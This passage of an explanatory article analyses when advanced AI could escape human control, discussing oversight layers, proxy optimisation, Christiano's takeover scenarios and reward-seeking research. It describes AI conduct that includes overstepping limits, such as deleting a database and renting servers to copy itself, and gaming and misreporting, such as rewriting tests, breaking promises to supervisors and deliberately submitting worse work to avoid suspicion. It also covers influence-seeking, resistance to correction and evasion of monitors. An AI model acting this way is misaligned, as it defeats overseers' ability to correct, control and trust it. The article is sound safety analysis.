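# Conditions for advanced AI to escape human control when several oversight institutions fail at once

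## The claim and its five conditions

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. European Union law requires providers of the most advanced models to take measures against loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify and report.

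Many people accept that AI systems pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in (such as a test score) for what their makers want. A stronger claim is that AI could escape the control of developers, evaluators, regulators, governments and automated monitors in the same period. A system with a flawed aim would still have to get past everyone whose job is to notice it and stop it. How hard that would be depends first on who those people are and what they can do.

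### The layers of oversight

An oversight layer is any body or system that can detect, limit or stop harmful AI behaviour. The layer closest to the AI is the developer's own safety team. Its members can read training records, internal test results and logs of use, and the company can halt a training run, take tools away from a model or withdraw it from service. Other layers rely heavily on what the safety team finds. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that detection depends on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little independent validation. The developer also has less power over a model with open weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because people who download it can run and alter it without the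 developer seeing.

Automated monitors work alongside the safety team. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that tracks what AI systems do and raises alarms. It is the only layer fast enough to check every action of a busy system, and if engineers have also set it up to block actions, it can stop one before it takes effect. Its coverage depends on which actions pass through it and which problems its builders thought to look for.

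Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. They see what the developer gives them, and they can warn about a release but not prevent it. Claims about the safety of AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

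Governments run their own evaluators. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described it as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

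At least in Europe, regulators have on paper the power that evaluators lack. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that a company can be fined merely for refusing a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

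The Commission has broad powers but much more limited knowledge of events. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

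The United States relies on self-regulation, which major AI developers confirmed in a September agreement with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In China, a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) places the guide within a wider official effort to prepare for AI emergencies.

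Security agencies belong in the same layer. They gather intelligence that no AI regulator has, and some can act against hostile activity on networks. It is less clear when they would act, since Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

Legislatures and courts have the strongest powers to compel of any oversight layer but the least information, which usually reaches them late through witnesses, litigants and the press. A legislature can ban a whole class of systems, and a judge can freeze accounts or order a company to stop. Both can also press the other layers to do their work. In August 2026, for example, Congress began asking why the American testing centre had stopped publishing.

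### Oversight and control

Regulations often conflate the ability to see a problem with the ability to prevent it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failure. It defines oversight as work that either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and that detects failures, remedies them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight includes incident reports, liability for damage and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave before its release.

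Manheim and Homewood's most useful point for the strong claim is that oversight prevents harm only if it leads to control. If a red team finds a dangerous flaw, somebody still has to change the system or keep it off the market. An alarm at night does nothing unless a person with the authority and the means to intervene is awake. Having a person involved is not enough either. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person formally approves each automated decision, but the process is not designed to use that person's judgement.

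*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea more exact by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of three functions: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. A failure in any of them is enough to lose control. The layers of oversight differ greatly in how much of this loop they cover. Outside evaluators can sense but hardly intervene, while the European Commission can intervene forcefully but learns little unless companies tell it. Arguably only the developer, together with its monitors, has all three functions, which makes a failure there more serious than a simple count of layers would suggest.

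Chin and colleagues also argue that control is a matter of degree and depends on who holds it and at what level. For example, a company that cannot correct its own model has lost control of it, but the country still has control if its government can cut the power to the data centre.

### Degrees of loss

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether humans could regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a large group of experts, describes systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

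RAND's definition, by Somani and colleagues, treats the failure as a human one. It covers situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Unlike the Code's wording, it sets a condition on the possible scale of the harm. It leaves open whether anyone can regain control afterwards.

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price. They rated these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the results to define three degrees of loss of control.

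A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One example is a coding system that deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and may require great sacrifice. In the "CyberChain Reaction" scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline despite its resistance. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

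The study separates deviations from the other categories at a loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure it took from a US national security threat assessment and adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. A literal reading of the EU Code would count the deleted database, but RAND's wording probably would not, because nothing about the episode was potentially catastrophic.

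Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. The three degrees therefore rank scenarios by economic damage, with no proper place for a loss of control that did little damage at first but was impossible to undo. The researchers are aware that such cases may exist. They call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to tell when control was lost and the damage may come only later.

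### The strong claim

Stated exactly, the strong claim is that AI systems could come to operate outside the control of their developers, evaluators, regulators, governments and automated monitors in the same period, before any of these layers has been repaired, and that people could then find no way to regain control. Extinction is not part of it, though permanence is. For the claim to be true, five conditions would have to hold together:

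1. Misdirection: the systems pursue something that the people responsible for them did not intend.
2. Resistance: the systems act to avoid correction.
3. Pace: their capabilities grow faster than every institution able to stop them can respond.
4. Joint failure: the oversight layers fail in the same period.
5. Irreversibility: people cannot regain control.

This division is this reference's own way of ordering arguments found in the literature, where they mostly appear apart from one another.

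Misdirection alone does not amount to loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that sufficient safety measures might still control a system that pursues the wrong objectives. A flawed system that accepts correction is an engineering problem. Uuk and colleagues regard a system that resists correction as qualitatively harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. The usual reason for expecting resistance is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that an agent pursuing almost any goal with enough determination will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any goal.

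The third condition must hold for every institution, so a regulator that needs two years to act is not evidence for the strong claim if the developer can switch the system off within an hour. The relevant response time is that of the quickest institution that is able and willing to stop the system, measured from the first sign of trouble until its decision takes effect.

The pace of AI progress and the joint failure of oversight layers are separate conditions, though they are easy to confuse because rapid progress can defeat several layers together. Layers could also fail together while AI advanced slowly, for example because they all relied on the same faulty test. Rapid progress could also overtake the layers one at a time, leaving time to repair each one before the next failed.

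Irreversibility separates the strong claim from Apollo's bounded cases, in which people regain control, though with difficulty. Preparation also looks weakest for this condition. Much research deals with preventing loss of control, but very little deals with what to do once a system is already operating outside human control (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

The evidence is just as lopsided. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the case as a whole "weakly plausible". This is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so we can infer little from the rating about the much more capable models of late 2026. All eight properties belong to AI systems, and most of them bear on misdirection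 and resistance. None concerns whether institutions respond in time or fail together, so the strong claim needs other evidence on those questions.

### Why "at once" matters

A hypothetical case shows what the fourth condition adds. A shipping company uses an AI agent to book cargo, and the developer has trained the agent to keep the service running without interruption. The agent rents servers with the company's money and finds that spare copies of itself on those servers can continue booking whenever engineers restart it, so it begins to rent more servers.

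The automated monitor records every rental but flags none, because its builders set it to look for stolen data and malicious code. After eighteen months without an incident, the developer's safety team now reads the logs only once a quarter. An outside evaluator passed the agent in the spring, but in a test where it had no means of payment. The regulator has asked for documents and is waiting for a reply. The first two failures are standard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which condenses roughly 250 possible accidents into about 30 types, includes both an overseer who observes accurately but has no category for the harm and one who has grown careless because of a good record.

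Then the company falls behind on its bills. The hosting firm sues, a judge freezes the account, and the servers go offline. Nobody in the courtroom knows that an AI agent was renting them. The engineers find out the following week, add server rentals to the monitor's list and retrain the agent. Four layers have failed together, and the result is a legal bill, which counts as a deviation on Apollo's scale.

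Suppose instead that the agent had spread its copies across a dozen hosts in several countries before the judgment. The court's order would have reached only one host, and the fifth layer would have failed in the same weeks as the other four, before anyone knew there was anything to repair. Or suppose the five failures had been spread over five years, with each repaired before the next. The agent would never have been free of all its overseers. Both versions have five failures, so even a long tally of past failures does not by itself support the strong claim, which requires the failures to overlap.

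### Routes with fewer conditions

Some forms of loss of control do not require all five conditions. The International AI Safety Report, as Uuk and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which competition and trust lead people to hand over important decisions until these become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise effectively. Passive loss of control can happen without any system resisting oversight, and perhaps without any system pursuing a wrong goal.

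Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may leave them unable to achieve what they want. They think systems far below superintelligence can cause such disruption, and that the potential for it has existed for a long time. Stix and colleagues add what they call pure malfunctions, which are breakdowns that involve no misaligned goal. They think a malfunction could set off a disaster even after researchers had solved the problem of giving AI the right aims, if society had by then reached a "state of vulnerability" in which one trigger was enough.

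The strong claim requires all five conditions, but people might lose control even if some of them aren't met. If researchers showed that advanced models always accept being shut down, the strong claim would fail at its second condition, but people could still hand over so much to the models that nobody dared to shut them down.

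## Bad proxies and what must be added to them

The weaker claim, that AI systems pursue flawed proxies, needs little defence, because people who work to targets did the same long before AI. But on its own it shows only that these systems aim at the wrong goals.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates it with a university department that wants good research but counts publications because they are easy to count. At first, the count and the research improve together. But the staff have limited time, and they eventually find that the quickest way to publish more is to send journals variations on the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

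Police departments in the United States, for example, track reported crime with a system called CompStat, and the results affect officers' promotion and pay. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, reports that one year the official crime rate in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that it had fallen by about 40%. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they are rough. If they are close to right, crime did fall, perhaps for reasons other than CompStat, but about half of the reported drop was misreporting.

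### A model of an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the idea into a set of theorems. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, so a state s is a list of L numbers. True utility, U(s), and cost, C(s), both rise with every attribute. Because resources are limited, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

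The designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they give a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a proxy utility function that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world little by little to raise the proxy as far as the resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

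The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but users' attention is finite, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The designers choose revenue and engagement as the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes for these, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens with any other pair of attributes, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the decline.

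### Two attributes, with numbers

Neth reduces the model to two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), each with a floor of zero. True utility is x + y, and the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of an attribute takes twice the resources of the one before. In the best feasible state, resources are divided equally, x and y are both about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

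Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, and the robot's proxy counts only happiness. The constraint then gives the following path.

| What the robot does | x | y | Resources used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.00 | 3.00 | 16 | 6.00 |
| Spends the spare resources on x | 3.58 | 3.00 | 20 | 6.58 |
| Cuts y to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 20 | 6.00 |
| Cuts y to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 20 | 5.17 |
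| Cuts y to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 20 | 4.25 |

The robot's first move is a real improvement, and someone who judged the project at that point would call it a success. Its last move gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness, but the proxy still rises, as it does at every step.

How bad the end state is depends on how low the missing attribute can fall (its floor). If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would push happiness to 4.32 and true utility to −5.68. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this using a condition called compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. The theorem states that compactness holds if and only if every incomplete proxy eventually drives true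 utility below any given level, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough.

Neth thinks compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because real floors may not be low. If the world in the example starts with 2 units of each attribute, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the robot leaves people slightly better off even though compactness holds. It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth compresses x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states. The proxy still leads to a poor state, but compactness no longer holds.

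Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in the best feasible states at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor. If it holds, the first theorem implies that the robot's final state is not the best one. Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today. When this condition holds, the robot eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Actual Balance holds for the world that starts with 3 units of each attribute, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails for the world that starts with 2.

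Actual Balance is the more useful of these for judging real systems because people can check it case by case, by asking whether the proxy leaves out anything whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain. This is probably true of most things that matter. However, the theorems concern the long run, as Neth acknowledges, and none of them includes a timescale for the damage. If a proxy takes forty years to go wrong, even a slow regulator has time to act.

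### How people keep a bad proxy under control

Later in the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a human who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the robot off. Eventual harm is then no longer guaranteed, because the human can always switch the robot off.

If the robot may waste resources, it could ruin an attribute missing from the proxy for almost no gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off before it starts. If it wastes nothing, the human can benefit by building the proxy from the attributes that matter most in the current state. The robot improves the world for a while, and the human updates the proxy before it becomes outdated. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each such step raises true utility, provided that the robot does not change the world too quickly for people to react or hinder their attempts to adjust its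 objective.

These provisos are small-scale versions of the conditions on pace and resistance. They entered the model from asking when a bad proxy is safe to use, not from an attempt to argue about an AI takeover, and they show fairly precisely what the weaker claim lacks.

The model also assumes that the human can see what is happening, which Neth doubts. People who could measure every attribute would hardly need a proxy. Neth's remedy, "chill optimization", requires less observation. People run the system until things start getting worse, then stop it, build a better proxy and try again. Even this can fail if the harm comes late or if people blame it on something else. It also assumes that people can switch the system off. Neth mentions some evidence of language models resisting shutdown but considers it unclear how much of this is role-play.

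Ordinary cases of gaming meet these requirements. Suppose a coding agent's proxy is the number of tests its program passes, and it learns to rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program. A reviewer sees that the test file has changed, and the developer locks the file and retrains the agent. If the agent then finds another trick, the developer withdraws it. The developer never lost control, even though the agent was misdirected throughout. Agents also gamed a scorer outside the laboratory in July 2026, but gaming a score is different from resisting correction. The strong claim requires something that prevents people from noticing the problem, retraining the system and switching it off.

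### What Christiano adds

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to explain, in two parts, what that something might be.

Part I begins with the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no quick result to learn from. Machine learning makes persuading Bob much easier and helping him decide only a little easier, so measurable goals gradually displace those that are hard to measure. Companies eventually raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces eventually make the public feel safer by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

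For a while people notice these problems and repair the proxies. Then the economy becomes too complicated for anyone to work out the repairs by reasoning, so people leave the repairs to trial and error as well. That process needs a measure of success, and Goodhart's law applies to that measure too. Part I goes beyond the weaker claim here, because the proxy problem now affects the people and systems that were supposed to correct it. Christiano expects no clear moment at which everybody agrees that things have gone wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

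Part II concerns influence-seeking, behaviour that tends to gain or keep power over future events, whatever the final goal. Training tests a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. Once AI systems understand their situation, an influence-seeking system will also score well, because scoring well gets it more influence. Its makers therefore cannot use the score to distinguish it from a system that simply does what they want.

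Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals give a system reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals match the intended one. But training changes systems gradually, and it might give them roughly the right goal before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it.

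For AI to escape human control this way, influence-seeking must also survive attempts to remove it. If developers favour systems that seem well behaved, they also favour systems that are good at appearing well behaved. Christiano argues that suppression works only while the people or machines doing it understand more than the systems they oversee. Once AI understands more than people do, the overseers must be automated too, and the same training pressures act on them.

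The last premise is that society comes to depend on influence-seeking systems, which are useful and harmless for a long time because this is how they gain influence. Eventually society relies on them so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. At that point the systems have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from behaving well within existing institutions. Christiano expects this failure to come during a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster, when society is weakest. A few systems fail, the disruption exposes others to conditions they never met in training, and frightened people make it worse. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect.

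Part II therefore includes resistance, joint failure and irreversibility as well as misdirection. It depends less on rapid progress. Christiano thinks rapid progress makes everything worse, but he is worried even if the transition takes several years. The danger in this story is that AI systems advance faster than overseers' understanding of them, which could happen even at a moderate pace.

### Objections to Part I

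The LessWrong user grue_slinky, in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, doubts that people would pursue measurable goals so far. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints, and used it to plan his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to common sense. For grue_slinky, this is how new methods usually spread: people try them on everything, find out where they fail and stop using them there.

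The example works because Dantzig could check the menu before he ate. Part I concerns systems that act without anyone's approval, in an economy that largely depends on them. Still, the objection is right that Christiano has to explain why people would stop noticing. His explanation depends on a degree of complexity that no economy had reached when he wrote.

According to the critique, widely used machine learning showed no particular sign of Part I by the end of the 2010s. That observation is now old, but good evidence is hard to find even with more data. Clarke gave the example of predictive policing, where police departments kept using biased algorithms to meet their crime targets. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was not clear whether people would, on reflection, prefer the alternative of higher crime, higher costs and human bias. An example of a proxy displacing human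 values is convincing only if people agree on what they value.

A further objection is that measurability is only one factor in where machine learning does well. Machine learning also does better where there is plenty of data, and somebody could tell an equally worrying story about the neglect of fields with little data. This weakens Part I as a forecast, but does much less to weaken Part II, whose argument would hold for any training objective that a clever system could satisfy for its own reasons.

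In the discussion under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano said he had assumed no change in the strength of competition in Part I, which some readers had taken to predict fiercer competition. He argued that organisations with measurable goals already tend to beat the rest, and that AI would widen their advantage. He was agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the measured objective or unrelated values that arose in training, and thought the difference mattered little for his argument.

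### Force and coordination

Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, commented on Christiano's post with a different complaint, that its wording misled readers into imagining a takeover without force. The news site Vox, for example, had summarised the first scenario as human irrelevance. Shulman argued that any army that mattered by then would consist of robots, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that even a united humanity could not defeat.

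Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He did not want to make them central because he thought failure would come earlier. He expected AI systems to have easier ways to win than a clean war against everyone, and a reader who pictured such a war might think human unity was enough to prevent it.

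Shulman's point matters for irreversibility because a company or government that loses control of its software can normally send someone to unplug it. A scenario in which this never works needs an explanation of what stops that person. Shulman also doubted that the world would stay halfway between control and loss of control. He thought people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the rest, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would eventually lose almost everything.

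Another commenter questioned whether a correlated failure was likely. Society might already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that does not make such coups likely. The most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. A reply pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement among them. They did not need to trust each other, only to see that the old order could no longer punish them.

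The precedent shows that separate actors can defect together, but not when AI systems would do so. One reader who returned to the post for examples found it too vague on this point. The post does not specify whether the systems must control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they must cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one. The reader therefore thought the scenario less likely, which seems fair. Christiano explains how a joint failure could become permanent more convincingly than why the failures would happen at the same time.

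### Evidence from training

Part II also makes a claim about training that researchers can begin to test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to do what its grader rewards behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

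Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a world in which the grader preferred one option and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader, their behaviour will differ, and the size of the difference measures reward-seeking. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

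When tested on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, the method identified the right authority in most cases. However, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

Next they applied it to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. The first tests involved trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with that of the users, the leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities instead, the results changed comparatively little between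 versions. This makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

In a harder test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded completion and the leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

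The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so the documents had not made it dishonest. It mostly kept its word only after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the honest version would find the test result reassuring, even though the model's honesty depended on what the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the test files. On short Python tasks, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning one particular way to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

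The study's evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, without the safety training that a released model would receive. Most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably, and a future model might recognise the planted beliefs. The study is still strong evidence for misdirection, because it shows a model choosing the grader's wishes over what it had learned its developers wanted.

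An early toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that training has this effect because the tasks are varied. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that helps with only one kind is reinforced in a hundredth of the training, while the habit of working out what will score well is reinforced in all of it. In the model, enough variety makes this habit dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

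Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalises such reasoning in a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Developers want variety because it makes models more capable, so this pressure would be hard to avoid.

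Neither study shows that models seek influence. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Only the second fits Part II, since the first might let people shut it down if that scored well. Their method cannot tell the two apart, because both follow the grader as long as there is one. Van der Weij and colleagues explain which traits spread. Influence-seeking could be such a trait, but it would first have to exist and be useful across many environments.

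Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model that comes closer to resistance. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Concealing this from an overseer goes beyond taking a shortcut. However, a model that cared only about its score would have the same reason to do it, so the case does not establish a wish to avoid correction.

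Reward-seeking weakens two of the three remedies for a bad proxy. It makes problems harder to notice, because the model behaves well wherever it expects to be graded. It also makes retraining less reliable, because a model that anticipates its grader already scores well, which leaves training little to penalise, and a penalty may only teach the model where it is checked. The third remedy, shutting the model down, still works unless the model also resists shutdown.

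### Whether resistance is necessary

Part I raises the possibility that people could lose control for good even if every off switch worked. Clarke noted that Christiano had not explained why people would be unable to change course, and proposed five mechanisms. First, any competitor that gave up AI alone would fall behind. Second, influential people who profit from AI capture the regulators. Third, it is unclear whether things are going badly, particularly since every measured quantity is improving. Fourth, society comes to depend on AI and forgets the skills it would need to replace it. Fifth, the AI systems oppose correction.

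Only this last mechanism involves resistance. Clarke thinks competition, regulatory capture and ambiguity mostly cause delay, while dependence and opposition could make the situation permanent. Shah also put most weight on dependence and opposition.

Clarke's historical cases show that a change can become hard to reverse with or without anyone resisting its reversal. Farming arguably made life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder labour and a poorer diet. No one had to stop farming communities from returning to hunting and gathering, because they had grown too large to live that way and had probably lost many of the necessary skills. In New Zealand, by contrast, British settlement began with trade that made Māori tribes better off. Each tribe needed guns because its rivals had them, and in 1848 over 30% of the country was sold for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once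 the British were established, they secured their position by breaking agreements, confiscating land and fighting wars.

Farming is the better precedent for a loss of control without resistance, but a farming community could not give up farming and keep its harvests. A society that depends on AI can instead keep its systems and change what they aim at. YouTube's recommendation system began by maximising clicks, and the company later altered it to learn from users' feedback, without closing the site. As long as AI systems accept correction, a society that depends on them can still correct them, though its dependence is a reason to do so carefully.

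People might still fail to repair the systems, because they may not agree on what is wrong or because no company or country may be willing to pay for the repair alone. This gradual disempowerment could last indefinitely, but it would be a passive loss of control, not an escape by the systems. The stronger claim, that AI escapes human control, requires systems that resist correction, and the evidence for such resistance is much weaker than the evidence that systems pursue bad proxies.

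A bad proxy may itself lead a system to resist reform, without a separate cause. Clarke imagines an automated police service whose proxy is a low number of complaints. If it plans only until the end of the day, it might offer better protection to people who agree not to complain, but it has no reason to interfere with next year's reforms. A more general system with a longer horizon would have a reason, because replacing it could make complaints rise. It might divide its opponents or undermine research into better systems to keep complaints low.

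## How fast AI capabilities could grow

The condition on pace compares the speed of AI progress with the response time of institutions, because a system that resists reform is harder to deal with if it improves faster than the people trying to reform it can react. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most arguments for a fast takeoff start from AI doing AI research.

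### AI that does AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase now refers to any sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research.

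*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes automated AI research as a feedback loop. Better AI systems do more of the research, and do it faster, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Older technologies have similar loops. For example, engineers design computer chips with tools that run on computer chips. But as long as people do most of the research, a better tool speeds up only a small part of it. As AI takes over more of the work, each improvement speeds up a larger part.

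AI can speed up its own development by improving either hardware or software. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately. In most models, researchers therefore hold computing power fixed to test whether software improvements alone could sustain an explosion in AI capabilities.

OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one set of tests AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that AI at the level of top experts would cost no more to run than today's systems. Even the low end, 2 million, is hundreds of times the staff of a leading AI company.

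### The standard model

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Its central equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general, is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

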